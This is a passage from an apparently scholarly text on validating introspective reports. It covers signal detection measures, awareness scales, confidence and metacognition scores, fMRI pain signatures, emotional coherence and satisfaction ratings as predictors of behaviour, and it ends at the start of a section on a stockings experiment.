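The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. If the zero point is halfway between them, the blank trials centre on −d′/2 and the flash trials on d′/2. Let c be the position of the criterion. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The hit rate is the share of the flash curve above c, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the blank curve above c, so

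z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A c of 0 means that the observer has no leaning either way. A positive c means that they are cautious about saying yes, and a negative c means that they say it readily. Suppose that two observers watch the same faint flashes:

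| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Second observer | 50% | 5% | 0 | −1.64 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The two observers have almost the same sensitivity, although the first reports 80% of the flashes and the second only 50%. The equations predict that if the first observer adopted the second's criterion, they would have 51% hits and 5% false alarms, nearly identical to the second observer's results. Without blank trials, a researcher could only count reported flashes and would think the first observer saw far more.

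Visual illusions show that c can change because things look different to people, and not only because people describe them differently. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Suppose someone has to say whether each line is longer than a reference line. If the arrowheads make every line look longer, the person will say "longer" more often both when it is true and when it is false. Hits and false alarms rise together, so c falls while d′ may hardly change, even though the lines look different. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, therefore treat a shift in c as ambiguous until some other measure shows whether the experience changed.

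A d′ above zero also doesn't establish that the person consciously experienced the flash. Peirce's sensitivity, for example, was above zero for the pressures he rated 0.

### A four-step scale of seeing

A yes-or-no question gives people nowhere to put a half-seen flash, and a cautious person will probably call it unseen. In 2004 Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard tried to solve this by letting observers make up their own categories. They flashed coloured shapes at various places on a screen and asked people to describe how clearly they had experienced the shape, the colour and the position. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the participants in a pilot experiment and the five in the main one all settled on four steps. These became the Perceptual Awareness Scale:

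| Rating | Label | Meaning, when the task is to detect a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No experience | The person was not aware of any square |
| 1 | Brief glimpse | A vague sense that there had been a square |
| 2 | Almost clear experience | Almost certain of having seen a square, but the experience is ambiguous |
| 3 | Clear experience | No doubt about it |

Researchers have since used the scale in many experiments, often taking a 0 to mean that the person did not consciously see the stimulus. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) objects that later users have dropped the separate ratings for shape, colour and position, and now use a single number for the visibility of the whole stimulus. A person might truthfully report a glimpse of something and have no idea of its colour. In an experiment on the unconscious effect of colour, the rating would therefore not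 show whether the person saw the colour. Researchers also change the wording of the labels between studies.

People may also shift where they draw the line between 0 and 1. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tried to move that line in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*. Participants watched a rapid stream of striped textures. In three-quarters of the trials, one texture contained a square for 30 milliseconds. After each trial, participants rated their experience of a square from 0 to 3. In one session, they heard an unpleasant tone and lost one cent of a €5 bonus whenever they answered 0 after a square had appeared. In the other, they received the same penalty whenever they answered 1, 2 or 3 and no square had appeared. The researchers told them to keep reporting what they actually experienced.

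With any rating from 1 to 3 counted as a "yes", the criterion moved from −0.59 in the first session, when misses were costly, to 0.60 in the second, when false alarms were. Sensitivity moved much less, from 1.29 to 1.59. These averages imply that a typical participant would have reported at least a glimpse of a square on about 48% of the trials without one in the first session and about 8% in the second. On trials with a square, the figures would be 89% and 58%. An earlier group of 16 people showed a comparable shift in a similar task where they simply pressed a button for "yes".

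### What a shifting criterion does to brain measures

Neuroscientists studying the brain activity that goes with conscious seeing often show people the same faint stimulus many times, then sort the trials by whether people report seeing it. They use activity on the "unseen" trials to measure unconscious processing and activity on the "seen" trials to measure conscious processing. Fahrenfort and colleagues showed with a simulation that both measures can rise when participants are cautious about reporting that they saw the stimulus.

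In a hypothetical experiment, the internal signal has strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five trials with a square. If a participant says "seen" for anything above 2, the signal averages 1.5 on unseen trials and 4 on seen ones. If the participant becomes more cautious and says "seen" only above 3, the trial with strength 3 changes groups. It was the weakest seen trial and becomes the strongest unseen one, so the averages rise to 2 and 4.5 even though the signals have not changed.

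The same thing happened in recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. Fahrenfort and colleagues trained a program to tell from this activity whether a square had been on the screen. When they sorted the trials by report, the program did better for sessions in which participants had been cautious. The difference appeared around 266 and 430 milliseconds after the square, but not at 137. It disappeared when they left the trials unsorted, so it came from the sorting and not from a better view of the square.

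The effect appeared mainly in the unseen trials for participants who used the simple button press, and mainly in the seen trials for those who used the four-step scale. Further simulations suggested that where the effect appears depends on how easy the square is to detect and how cautious people are overall. Two laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about how much the brain does with an unseen square merely because one had more cautious participants.

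### The dispute over the penalties

Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*, replied that none of this was a reason to distrust the scale, which Overgaard helped invent. They said researchers had known for decades that reports depend on a criterion, and that few took a 0 as proof that a person had experienced nothing. An imperfect measure can still be useful, as an imperfect medical test is. Most studies test only whether brain activity differs between clearer and less clear experiences, and a shift in the criterion would change the size of that difference but not create one.

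They also thought that the penalties would have disrupted any psychological test. If researchers fined one group for answers that suggested extraversion and another for answers that suggested introversion, the groups would appear to have different personalities, but only because of the fines. They also objected to the instruction to press 0 only if "100% convinced" that no square had appeared, because it made participants judge how sure they were about the screen, whereas the scale is supposed to measure how clear their experience was.

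In *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'* (2025), Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues answered that participants had seen the proper labels throughout, that one sentence was unlikely to have changed the outcome, and that the feedback had always been truthful. They disputed that treating a 0 as "not seen" was rare, because published descriptions of the scale define a 0 as not even the faintest sensation, and studies of unconscious memory use it that way. They also pointed to experiments without penalties, in which the criterion shifted because the stimulus appeared more often in some blocks of trials than in others.

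The reply about truthful feedback leaves part of the objection unanswered. The tones indicated whether a square had been on the screen. Participants who had a faint impression of a square when there was none lost money for reporting it honestly, and could avoid the loss only by reporting less than they had experienced. The fines therefore encouraged what Titchener called the stimulus error, which is describing the stimulus instead of the experience. The experiment shows that people can shift their ratings a long way under pressure, but not how far the ratings drift when researchers use the scale as its inventors recommend.

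The experiments that changed only how often the stimulus appeared provide stronger evidence, because researchers routinely vary this without thinking of it as a manipulation. They support the narrower conclusion that amounts of "unconscious processing" are not comparable between studies that showed the stimulus at different frequencies. Sandberg and Overgaard's defence covers the simpler question of whether clearer and less clear trials differ, but not how much the brain can do with a stimulus the person did not see at all.

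### Confidence and how researchers score it

Many researchers ask people how sure they are that their answer was right, rather than how clear the experience was. An advantage of confidence ratings is that researchers can check them against whether the answer was right. A person has good metacognitive accuracy if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

The simplest score for how well confidence tracks accuracy is the average confidence for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Another is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For Peirce's 1,125 judgements, this chance is 64%, where 50% would mean that his confidence was unrelated to his accuracy. The 64% overstates how well he could judge his own accuracy, because the heavier weights made him both more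 accurate and more confident. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the difficulty constant.

Even then, an easy task tends to produce a higher score than a hard one. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau designed meta-d′ to deal with this. It rests on the following reasoning:

1. If people based their confidence on exactly the same internal signal as their answer, signal detection theory would predict how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones for any given d′.
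2. Researchers take the confidence ratings that a person actually gave and find the d′ that would best account for them. This value is meta-d′.
3. They divide meta-d′ by the person's real d′. The result is known as the M-ratio.

Suppose someone has a d′ of 1.6 at telling left-tilted stripes from right-tilted ones, but their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones only as well as the theory predicts for a d′ of 1.2. Their M-ratio is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, which suggests that some of the information behind their answers did not reach their confidence ratings.

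Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested meta-d′, the M-ratio and 15 other measures on six large sets of data. One test changed a few ratings, lowering confidence by one step for correct answers and raising it by one step for wrong answers. A good measure should fall after these changes, and all 17 did. In one set of data, changing 2% of the trials lowered meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. But many of the measures still varied strongly with how well people did the task, a problem the M-ratio was meant to remove. People's scores were very consistent between two halves of the same data, but for most measures, a person's score on one occasion poorly predicted their score on another. It is therefore risky to conclude from a single session that one person is more introspective than another.

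Meta-d′ also leaves out things that matter for the study of experience. It is meant to be unaffected by how confident people are overall, so two people could have the same meta-d′ even if one calls almost every impression a guess and the other is nearly always sure. It does not measure what the experience was like, either. One person may be confident because the stripes looked sharp, and another because of a hunch without any visual image. The method can be applied outside vision wherever there is a right answer, including to a chess player's confidence in a move.

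Some evidence suggests that confidence and clarity are partly separate. Sandberg and Overgaard describe an experiment in which people received false feedback either about their accuracy after reporting a weak glimpse, or about their confidence ratings. The two kinds changed their answers differently.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues went further by checking confidence against a third kind of response. People saw a line for half a second. On some trials, they then said whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line and whether their confidence was high or low. On others, they used a mouse to stretch a new line until it matched the one they had seen. They did not know which task would follow, so they could not look at the line differently for each.

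The researchers tried to bias the answers in three ways. One group saw lines with the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Another lost five points for one kind of mistake and one point for the other. A third saw one kind of line three times as often as the other. In earlier work, the illusion had changed the lengths that people reproduced, but penalties and frequencies had not. All three methods affected both whether people answered "longer" or "shorter" and how confident they were. A person can therefore become more confident that a line is long even if it doesn't look any longer.

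This is useful evidence against treating confidence as a direct measure of experience. The reproduced lines are also imperfect evidence of experience. People lost a point when their line was too far from the real length, so someone who knew about the illusion could have tried to correct for it.

### Agreement in free descriptions

All these methods limit what people can report, because the researcher chooses the questions in advance. This matters in a long dispute about how rich visual experience is. In a classic experiment by George Sperling, people saw an array of letters for an instant and could name only a few. When a cue just after the letters vanished told them which row to report, they could name almost all the letters in that row. Some researchers conclude that people saw every letter clearly but could not hold them all in memory. Others think people had only a vague impression of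 most letters, which the cue helped them resolve. Asking people to name letters has not settled the dispute.

In *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image*, Chuyin, Koh and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe images in their own words. They recruited 801 people online, of whom 670 finished the task, and analysed the answers of 600. Each person saw 21 images, each shown for between 67 and 267 milliseconds and then covered by a pattern. After each image, they typed up to five words about it and rated their confidence in each word.

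Chuyin and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so they scored each word for what they called intersubjective agreement. A word scores highly if many people use it for one image and few use it for the others. Ten people saw a picture containing the Eiffel Tower for 67 milliseconds, and six of them typed "eiffel-tower". Nobody typed it for any of the other 419 images, so it scored 1, the maximum. The word "grass", which people also used for other pictures, scored 0.84. A score of 0.5 means that people were no more likely to use the word for that image than for a typical image from the rest of the set.

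Half of the words scored 0.96 or more, and higher scores went with slightly higher confidence. The set happened to contain 24 pairs of almost identical pictures, and separate groups of 30 people described the two pictures in each pair in very similar words, which is good evidence of reliability. Chuyin and colleagues concluded that even a brief glance gives people a detailed conscious experience, not just a general impression.

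Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, reasoned that if the score captures the richness of experience, it should fall when the experience becomes poorer. They repeated the study with the original images, with blurred copies and with black-and-white copies, using about 200 people for each version. Then they ran all three again after registering their predictions. The average scores were:

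| | Original | Blurred | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.964 |
| Second round | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.967 |

Removing the colour never lowered the score. Blurring lowered it only in the second round, and then very slightly. As a check that the blurring was strong enough to matter, other people rated how rich their experience of each image was, from 0 to 1. Sharp images averaged 0.50 and blurred ones 0.25.

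Other results suggested that language was part of the explanation. Words that are rare in English tended to score higher in all six experiments. Confidence did not rise with the score in any of them, or in a further experiment that used the original instructions. Between 24% and 30% of the words did not describe anything in the picture. Many of these were judgements such as "cute", but some named absent objects that would have suited the scene, such as a book or a horse. People may have grasped the general kind of scene and guessed at its contents, or they may really have seemed to see these objects. Hirschhorn and Mudrik lean towards guessing because people were less confident about these words than about objects that were in the picture. But people might also be less sure of something they only faintly seemed to see.

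They also give a thought experiment in which every picture in a set shows the Eiffel Tower from a different angle. People would type "tower" and "Paris" for all of them, and the scores would be low, however rich each experience was. The score depends on the other pictures in the set, unlike the richness of someone's experience of one picture.

The result is less conclusive because the scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to show a difference. A version of the measure with harder comparisons might do better. Also, the evidence that blurred images gave a poorer experience came from people's ratings of their experience, so one kind of report was used to check another, and the problem of coordination remains. The black-and-white images hardly need such a check, since they plainly lack the colour of the originals. It is sensible to test a measure by changing the experience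 in a known direction and seeing whether the scores change as expected, even when nobody can say exactly how rich the experience was to begin with.

### Experiments without a report

Pressing a button to report an image takes attention, a decision and a movement. Some of the difference in brain activity between "seen" and "unseen" trials may therefore come from reporting rather than seeing, so researchers have designed experiments in which people don't report what they see.

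Binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different image and people see the two alternately, suits this approach. If the images are patterns drifting in different directions, the eyes tend to follow whichever one the person is seeing, so researchers can estimate from eye movements when the experience switches, without asking. As *Methodological issues in consciousness research* explains, they can then compare brain activity with and without reports to try to subtract the activity due to reporting. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) finds that activity towards the back of the brain often follows what a person is seeing even without a report, whereas activity at the front seems more closely related to the task and to introspection. A researcher who had used only button presses could easily have counted the frontal activity as part of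 seeing.

Even when people don't have to press a button to report what they see, they may still notice that the pattern has changed and think about it. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, add that people with little to do tend to turn their attention inward, so a session without a task may contain mental activity that a session with a task would not. Subtracting one session from the other would then fail to isolate the effect of reporting. They examined several published comparisons of this kind and found a methodological problem or another possible explanation in every one.

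*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* notes that the eye movements probably reflect events that come before awareness, such as the reflex that keeps an image steady on the retina. If so, they could change slightly before the experience does, or when it doesn't change at all. Researchers trust eye movements because they have matched the reports of people who were pressing buttons, so any systematic error in those reports could carry over into an experiment where nobody reports anything. If the eyes followed one pattern while the person would have said they saw the other, the experimenter could find out only by asking.

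## Checking reports of emotion and pain against body and behaviour

An experimenter can check a report of seeing a square against what was on the screen, but has no comparable fact against which to check a student's report of being nervous before an exam. Her heart may be racing because she ran for the bus, she may look calm because she hides her nerves, and she may stay at home because she has flu. Heart rate, expression and attendance are connected with nervousness, but none is nervousness itself, so researchers ask whether her ratings fit with several such measures.

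A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not agree with measures of things it should be unrelated to. A questionnaire on exam nerves should give high scores to students whose hands tremble as they open the paper, and lower scores to calm students who tend to complain. The measures also need separate sources of error. Some students tend to tick high numbers on any questionnaire, which can make two questionnaires agree whether or not they measure nerves, but this habit won't make the students' hands tremble.

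### Pain and the heat that causes it

Pain is the easiest feeling to check this way, because an experimenter can heat a patch of skin to an exact temperature. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, did this with 114 healthy people in four experiments. In the first experiment, they found the temperatures that each of 20 people rated 1 (warm but not painful), 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. These averaged 41.0, 43.3, 45.4 and 47.1°C.

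Ratings rose with temperature, but people differed a good deal. The temperature that people rated 3 had a standard deviation of 2.1°C, so someone one standard deviation above the average needed 45.4°C to report a 3, while the average person rated that temperature 5. Temperature alone can't show whether such a person felt less pain from the same heat or used the higher numbers only for worse pain.

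Wager and colleagues wanted a measure of pain that did not depend on the person's rating. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and built the measure as follows:

1. They divided the brain image into small blocks and kept those in areas that earlier research had linked to pain.
2. A program gave each block a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum of activity best predicted people's ratings.
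3. For a new person, they multiplied the activity in each block by its weight and added the results.

The total is the signature response:

response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a is the activity in a block and w is its weight. When the program was trained on 19 of the 20 people and tested on the one left out, its predictions were off by about one point on the nine-point scale.

They then applied the same weights to new people. The program classed a scan as showing pain if the response exceeded a cut-off. In an easier test, it compared two scans of the same person and picked the one showing more pain.

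| Comparison | People | Painful heat classed as painful | Other condition classed as not painful | Correct choice between two scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat and warmth, in people rejected by a partner | 40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat and a photograph of the ex-partner | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |

The 93% figures are slightly inflated. Wager and colleagues used a different scanner for that group, so they chose a new cut-off to suit its data. The group of 40 provides a stricter test because they kept the cut-off from the first experiment.

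The photographs tested discriminant validity. Everyone in that group had recently been through a break-up and still felt rejected. Seeing a photograph of the ex-partner upset them about as much as the heat did and activated many of the same brain areas, but the pattern of activity within those areas was different. Still, at the fixed cut-off, the program would have classed 27% of people as in physical pain while they looked at a photograph of an ex-partner, and 12% while they looked at one of a friend.

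In the last experiment, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, once openly and once while believing they were getting no drug. At the peak dose, the signature response fell by 53%, equally in both cases. A wish to please the experimenter can't explain the fall in people who didn't know they had received a painkiller.

In the group of 33, the signature also correlated more strongly with reported pain (0.73) than with temperature (0.65), and it still predicted pain ratings after Wager and colleagues adjusted for temperature. However, it also distinguished strong warmth from mild warmth when nobody reported pain, so it was not purely a measure of pain.

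### Whether a brain measure can overrule a rating

If a patient says she is in severe pain but her signature response is below the cut-off, someone has to decide whether to rely on her report or the measurement.

The signature might come to correct ratings, as thermometers came to correct touch, because it combines many ratings from many people, so random errors in any one rating matter less. But scientists could also test thermometers against one another, without relying on touch. When Wager and colleagues calculated the 93%, they counted a trial as painful if the participant had called it painful. Every disagreement therefore counted as a mistake by the signature, so the 93% can't show that the signature is ever right when a rating is wrong.

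Even if we take the 93% at face value, a patient who reports pain but has a low response is probably telling the truth. Suppose 95% of patients who say they are in pain really are. Out of 1,000 patients who report pain, 950 are in pain, and about 67 of them (7%) would have a low response. About 47 of the 50 who are not in pain would also have a low response. So about 59% of the patients with a low response would be in pain. With the 85% and 78% from the stricter test, the figure would be about 79%.

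Wager and colleagues do not propose using the signature to dispute patients' reports of pain. They note that it could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain, that they had not validated it for clinical pain, and that it might be less accurate in patients than in healthy people. Pain in the gut, for example, may produce a different pattern from pain in the skin.

Later work suggests that a brain signature captures only part of what people mean by pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing signatures could not predict how much pain people showed in their faces. The researchers trained a new signature on facial expressions, and it had little or no overlap with the signatures for pain ratings or heat. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* concludes that heat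 and deliberate mental control change pain through different brain systems. If so, a person who has learned to think differently about a pain could report less of it while the signature response to the heat stayed the same, and neither measure would be wrong.

The signature would be most useful for people who can't rate their own pain. Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) explain in *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain* that self-report has long been the gold standard, and that people who can't speak may get poor treatment as a result. In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) set out to adapt adult signatures to newborn babies. A high response would show that a baby's brain is reacting much as an adult's does in pain, which is useful evidence, particularly alongside crying and grimacing.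 But researchers trust the signature in adults because they can compare it with people's own ratings, which babies can't give.

### Whether feeling, face and body move together

Pain researchers can set the temperature of a heated patch of skin, but emotion researchers can't set how much sadness a film produces, even if they show everyone the same one. So they record several responses during the film and check whether these rise and fall together.

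*Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the best studies of this kind. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt from second to second. Trained observers rated their faces, or electrodes recorded the muscles used in smiling and frowning. Researchers also recorded bodily responses such as heart rate and sweating. They then correlated these measures within each person, allowing for delays, because sweating, for example, may lag behind a feeling by a few seconds.

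Calculating the correlation between reported emotion and bodily measures separately for each person matters because people's bodies and habits differ. If an anxious athlete has a slower pulse than a calm smoker, comparing the two would suggest that anxiety slows the heart. Tracking the athlete's anxiety and pulse during a film shows whether her pulse rises when her anxiety does.

| Studies | Feeling and behaviour | Feeling and physiology |
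|---|---|---|
| United States, average of five and seven studies | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Cyprus, one study | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Japan, one study | 0.30 | 0.53 |

In the American results, correlations with feeling ranged from 0.13 to 0.74 for behaviour and from 0.09 to 0.43 for physiology. Individuals differed even more. In one study, the correlation between feeling and physiology was −0.95 for one participant and 0.99 for another.

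Some of these figures are probably too high. Several of the studies tried a range of time lags and kept the strongest correlation, and Mauss and colleagues dropped the plus and minus signs before averaging. Both steps can make unrelated signals appear related.

How well ratings match bodily responses also depends on which feeling people rate. In an Austrian study that Mauss and colleagues describe, students watched film clips and rated how pleasant and how exciting each one was. Sweat responses correlated at 0.57 with excitement and 0.22 with pleasantness. The Japanese study may have found a high figure for physiology because it used ratings of arousal, while the others used pleasantness or named emotions. A researcher who checked ratings of sadness against sweating could therefore conclude that the ratings were poor when sweating was the wrong measure to compare them with.

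### What weak agreement might mean

Theories like Ekman's support the view that a single mechanism produces the feeling, the expression and the bodily change. A charging bear, for example, triggers fear, which makes the person feel afraid, scream and sweat. On this view, if the three don't match, at least one of them is a poor measure of fear, and it may be the person's own rating of how afraid they feel.

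Russell and Barrett hold the other view, that no such mechanism exists. People call an episode "fear" when enough of its parts resemble what they think of as fear, and the parts need not occur together. A person can be afraid without a racing heart, so a steady pulse is not evidence against their report.

The results fit neither view in its simplest form. If the parts of an emotion were unconnected, their correlations would be close to zero, but in the studies that Mauss and colleagues reviewed, all six significance tests of feeling and behaviour found a link, as did seven of the twelve for feeling and physiology. If one mechanism controlled every part, feelings should agree about equally well with the face and the body, and agreement should increase with the strength of the emotion. But feelings usually agreed better with the face, and only two of the five studies that looked at strength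 found that agreement increased with it.

*Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* describes a third possibility, that a fast, automatic system governs the body, while a slower, more deliberate and partly independent system governs what people say and how they behave. This would explain why reports agree better with faces than with heart rates. It would also make facial expression a less independent check on a report, because someone who wanted to seem cheerful could adjust both their face and their report.

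People do control their faces, and when experimenters told participants to hide their emotions, their reported feelings matched their behaviour and physiology less closely. In another study, feelings and bodily responses agreed most closely in experienced meditators, less closely in dancers, and least in people with no training in either. This could mean that some people rate their feelings poorly and improve with practice. But meditators might also be more inclined to notice their heartbeat and base their ratings on it, in which case the closer agreement would not show that they were better at reporting emotion.

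### Looking for a bodily pattern for each emotion

If each emotion has its own bodily pattern, researchers should be able to identify an emotion from enough bodily measurements. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested this by combining 202 studies in which researchers provoked emotions in the laboratory and recorded responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating.

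Siegel and colleagues found average increases in about 59% of the bodily measures across emotions, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied widely between studies, and the method used to evoke it, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of that variation. They concluded that an emotion is a varied set of episodes. An angry person may shout, freeze or smile, and the body has to support whichever of these they do.

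An earlier review by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig seems to disagree with Siegel and colleagues' review, but both can be right. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, Kreibig examined 134 studies and found that anger usually changed the body in a consistent direction, including raising heart rate and diastolic blood pressure, the pressure between heartbeats. Heart rate could rise in every episode of anger and still not identify anger, because it also rises when people climb stairs. The measure can therefore converge with anger, as Kreibig found, without discriminating it from other states, as Siegel and colleagues found.

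Supporters of fixed patterns can reply that laboratory emotions are too weak to reveal them. Looking at an upsetting photograph is not much like discovering a partner's affair, and a clear pattern might appear only after the discovery. Siegel and colleagues object that if researchers blame every failure on weak methods or random error, no result could count against the theory. The objection is fair, but the group includes Barrett, whose theory the results favour, and a meta-analysis can only combine studies designed for other purposes. A better test would follow the same people through many episodes of one emotion, including intense ones.

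Training a program to recognise emotions doesn't settle the question either. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that researchers usually start with categories such as fear and sadness, choose the clips that best separate them, and train a program to tell the resulting brain or body patterns apart. If it succeeds, they may conclude that they have found the signature of fear. But they chose the categories themselves and left out the mixed and unusual cases that would have been hardest to classify.

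### How noise weakens a correlation

Two measures can also agree weakly because both are noisy, even if the things they measure are closely related. Suppose that each score is the true value plus a random error. The errors increase the spread of the scores but add nothing to the tendency of the two scores to vary together. A correlation divides that shared variation by the spreads, so it shrinks:

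observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from the true values. Suppose the true correlation between fear and sweating is 0.60, and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the fear rating and 0.50 for the sweat measure. Then

0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.38

Even if fear and sweating were perfectly related, measurement error would limit the observed correlation to 0.63. Most of that loss came from the sweat measure, and the fear rating was fairly reliable, so an observed correlation of 0.38 doesn't show that people were bad at reporting fear.

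If the same reliabilities applied to the American film studies, their correlation of 0.49 between feeling and behaviour would correspond to a true correlation of 0.77, and their 0.28 between feeling and physiology to 0.44. However, researchers seldom know the real reliabilities, because they can't produce exactly the same feeling twice. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If laughing shakes the electrodes, for example, the error in the sweat measure will rise with amusement and may make the agreement look stronger than it is.

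Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For noise to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.28, both measures would need a reliability of only about 0.28, or one would have to be even less reliable. The sweat measure in the Austrian study also agreed much better with excitement than with pleasantness, whereas a measure that was mostly noise would agree with neither.

Weak agreement also occurs outside emotion research. Mauss and colleagues note that different methods of measuring the same personality trait correlate at about 0.50 on average, and that parents' and teachers' reports of the same child's psychological problems often correlate at 0.30 or lower.

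Weak correlations are also easy to miss. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* found a statistically significant link in fewer than a third of the studies it reviewed. This does not necessarily mean that the ratings failed. If the expected correlation, after allowing for noise, is 0.20, a study that measured 50 people once each would find it significant at the 5% level only about 28% of the time. The review warns against concluding that no link exists.

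A more direct approach is to disturb the body and see whether feelings change. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* (Laulan, Millet and Rimmele, 2026), a plan published before any data were collected, proposes showing emotional pictures to 120 people. Forty young adults will breathe air with about 12% oxygen, comparable to an altitude of 4,000 metres, while 40 other young adults and 40 older adults breathe normal air. If people base their feelings partly on signals from the body, disrupting those signals should weaken the link between their reported arousal and their heart and skin responses. Low oxygen may also make people tired and careless with their ratings, so the researchers will measure that too. With 40 people in each group, the experiment can reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

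### Predicting what people do next

Economists have often preferred to judge people by what they do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, argue that brain scans can't validate ratings of happiness, because a researcher who claims to have found happiness in the brain must already have assumed that the ratings mean something. They looked instead at whether people who reported being dissatisfied with a situation later left it.

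Kaiser and Oswald used long-running surveys from Germany, Britain and Australia, with about 700,000 observations in total. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia and from 1 to 7 in Britain. The researchers checked whether, by the following year, each person had moved home, separated, changed jobs or stayed in hospital.

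They compared two ways of predicting each outcome. One used the single satisfaction rating. The other used a set of facts about the person, including income, education, employment, marital status, number of children and region. The table gives the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that each model accounts for, with the rating first:

| Outcome a year later | Germany | Britain | Australia |
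|---|---|---|---|
| Moved home | 0.091 and 0.089 | 0.177 and 0.173 | 0.195 and 0.220 |
| Separated | 0.154 and 0.151 | 0.192 and 0.180 | 0.193 and 0.191 |
| Changed jobs | 0.103 and 0.090 | 0.044 and 0.020 | 0.200 and 0.186 |
| Stayed in hospital | 0.135 and 0.132 | 0.162 and 0.165 | 0.127 and 0.129 |

The single rating did better in nine of the twelve cases, usually by a small margin. Kaiser and Oswald concede that this is not decisive, but find it impressive that one made-up number could compete with a whole set of facts. The comparison favours the rating more than it appears to. Both models allowed for each person's usual tendency to leave, so a fact could improve the predictions only if it changed over time, and an adult's education or region seldom does. The researchers also lacked consistent objective measures of health, which would have been the strongest alternative to the rating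 for predicting hospital stays.

Their more persuasive result is that the chance of leaving fell steadily as satisfaction rose, in all three countries and for all four outcomes. This held when they compared people with themselves. For example, people were more likely to quit after a year in which their job satisfaction was below their own average. Differences between people in how they use the numbers can't produce that pattern, because someone who habitually answers 8 is compared only with their own other answers.

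The ratings therefore contain information about something that affects what people do, though it need not be a feeling. An employee who has accepted another job may rate the old one a 3 because she has decided to leave, even if she feels no worse at work than she did last year. The end of a job or relationship is also an imperfect sign of dissatisfaction, since people leave jobs they like for better-paid ones, and some people are left by partners they were happy with.

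Kaiser and Oswald also found that the relationship was close to a straight line, especially in the upper part of the scale, where most answers fall. If the chance of leaving changes in equal steps with feeling, this suggests that each point on the scale represents an equal step in feeling. But if mild discontent hardly affects whether people quit, while the last stage before misery affects it greatly, the same straight line would mean that the points represent unequal steps. The surveys only relate ratings to actions, so they can't separate the two possibilities.

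Some critics think such ratings are not measurements, however well they predict behaviour. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* points out that feelings do not add up as lengths do. Two rods can be laid end to end to give a combined length, but there is no equivalent way to combine two worries. The psychologist S. S. Stevens avoided the problem by defining measurement as assigning numerals to objects by a rule, which makes almost any consistent scoring count. Kaiser and Oswald agree that feelings have no natural units, and say that nobody yet knows how people choose their numbers so consistently. Without knowing this, a company can still use the ratings to predict which employees are likely to quit, but a government can't use them to tell whether one policy relieves twice as much unhappiness as another.

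## Checking what people say about why they chose

Ratings of job satisfaction help predict which employees will quit, but they don't show why a particular employee left. An employee might say that she left because of the pay. She could be right, or she could have left because her closest friend at work had gone, and named pay because that is why people usually change jobs. To check explanations like hers, researchers need another way to identify the cause. They usually do this by changing one feature of a situation, seeing whether people's choices change with it, and then asking people what influenced them.

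### The stockings experiment

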